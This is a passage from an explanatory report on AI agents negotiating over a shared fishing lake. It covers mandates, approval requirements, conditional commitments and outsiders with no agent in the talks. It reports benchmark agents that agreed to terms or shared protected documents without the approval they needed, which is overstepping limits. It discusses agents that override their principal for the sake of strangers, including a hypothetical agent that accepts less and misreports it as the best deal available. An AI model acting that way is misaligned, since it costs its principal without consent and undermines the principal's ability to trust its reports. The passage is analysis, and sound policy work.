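| A mandate with limits and approval | Speed, and time spent answering | Its limits, to its own agent | The agent leaks the limits or forgets to ask |
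| A conditional commitment | The freedom to change course while others comply | Its commitment or its catches, to rivals | A rival's commitment is false |
| A neutral AI | Nothing, unless it accepts the proposal | Its interests, to the neutral system | The information leaks or a rival uses it later |

A company can adopt a mandate on its own and lose little by doing so. In Liu's benchmark, asking the owner for approval takes one turn of the negotiation, yet in 2 to 23 per cent of episodes the models agreed to terms or shared a protected document without the approval they needed. Liu tried both better prompts and a safeguard in the code on only one model, and neither made the agent much more faithful overall. A safeguard can block an 18-ton deal, but someone still has to negotiate a better one. Requiring approval is also impractical for assistants that send many requests a second.

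A mandate protects the lake only if its limits cover the total catch. A conditional commitment does more because it changes what rivals gain from overuse, and contracts worked well in several of the experiments described earlier. B could combine the two by authorising its agent to sign any agreement that gives B at least 24 tons a month, limits the total catch to half the stock, binds every user of the lake and lasts one season. The agent would have to ask B before signing anything else. A rival that read this mandate would know that B was willing to cooperate, so B might publish everything except the 24-ton minimum.

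Making one's own agent care more about other parties requires the most trust, because its owner bears the loss if rivals don't reciprocate, as happened with the orchard agents that valued everyone's harvest. This method makes more sense if a developer or regulator applies it to everyone's agents, but it would then be unclear whom those agents serve.

### People with no agent at the table

Loyal agents can agree to destroy a resource. If A and B had a discount factor of 0.45, they would value 50 tons a month forever at about 91 tons today, which is less than the 100 tons they could take now. Their agents could agree to empty the lake and split the fish, and still pass all five tests, even though this would leave nothing for anyone who wanted to fish there next year.

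Those future fishers have no agent in the talks and can't sign or refuse a contract. The same is true of a town downstream, or a small user whose share two larger users divide between them. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, asks whether people harmed by the combined result of many agents' deals will be able to reach anyone with the authority to fix it. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that the usual ways of controlling agents, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, will work on systems that act so fast and make decisions that are so hard to interpret. He names inclusivity, visibility and liability as principles for governing them.

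One response is to build some concern for outsiders into the agents. If every developer did so, no company could gain an advantage over its rivals by sending an agent without that concern. The protection would also apply where no regulator sets a catch limit.

The objection is that such an agent overrides its principal. B loses income to the agent's generosity without having agreed to it, and a software company decides how to weigh B's income against the interests of strangers. The agent may also be wrong about what helps, like the agents that requested too much computing power because they were trying to maximise everyone's welfare. Users who can switch freely may move to a model that puts them first, as the simulated users did when they copied whichever assistant earned more.

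The objection is strongest against an agent that hides what it is doing. If an agent tells B that it won't agree to a total catch above the sustainable yield, B can accept that, argue for a different limit or send somebody else. An outside authority could also impose the same limit on every company, and a loyal agent would then get B the best share it could within that limit. But if the agent accepts 28 tons a month instead of 30 for the sake of future fishers and reports that 28 was the best it could get, B loses 2 tons a month without knowing why. If the lake already holds as many fish as it can support, leaving those 2 tons uncaught doesn't help future fishers either.
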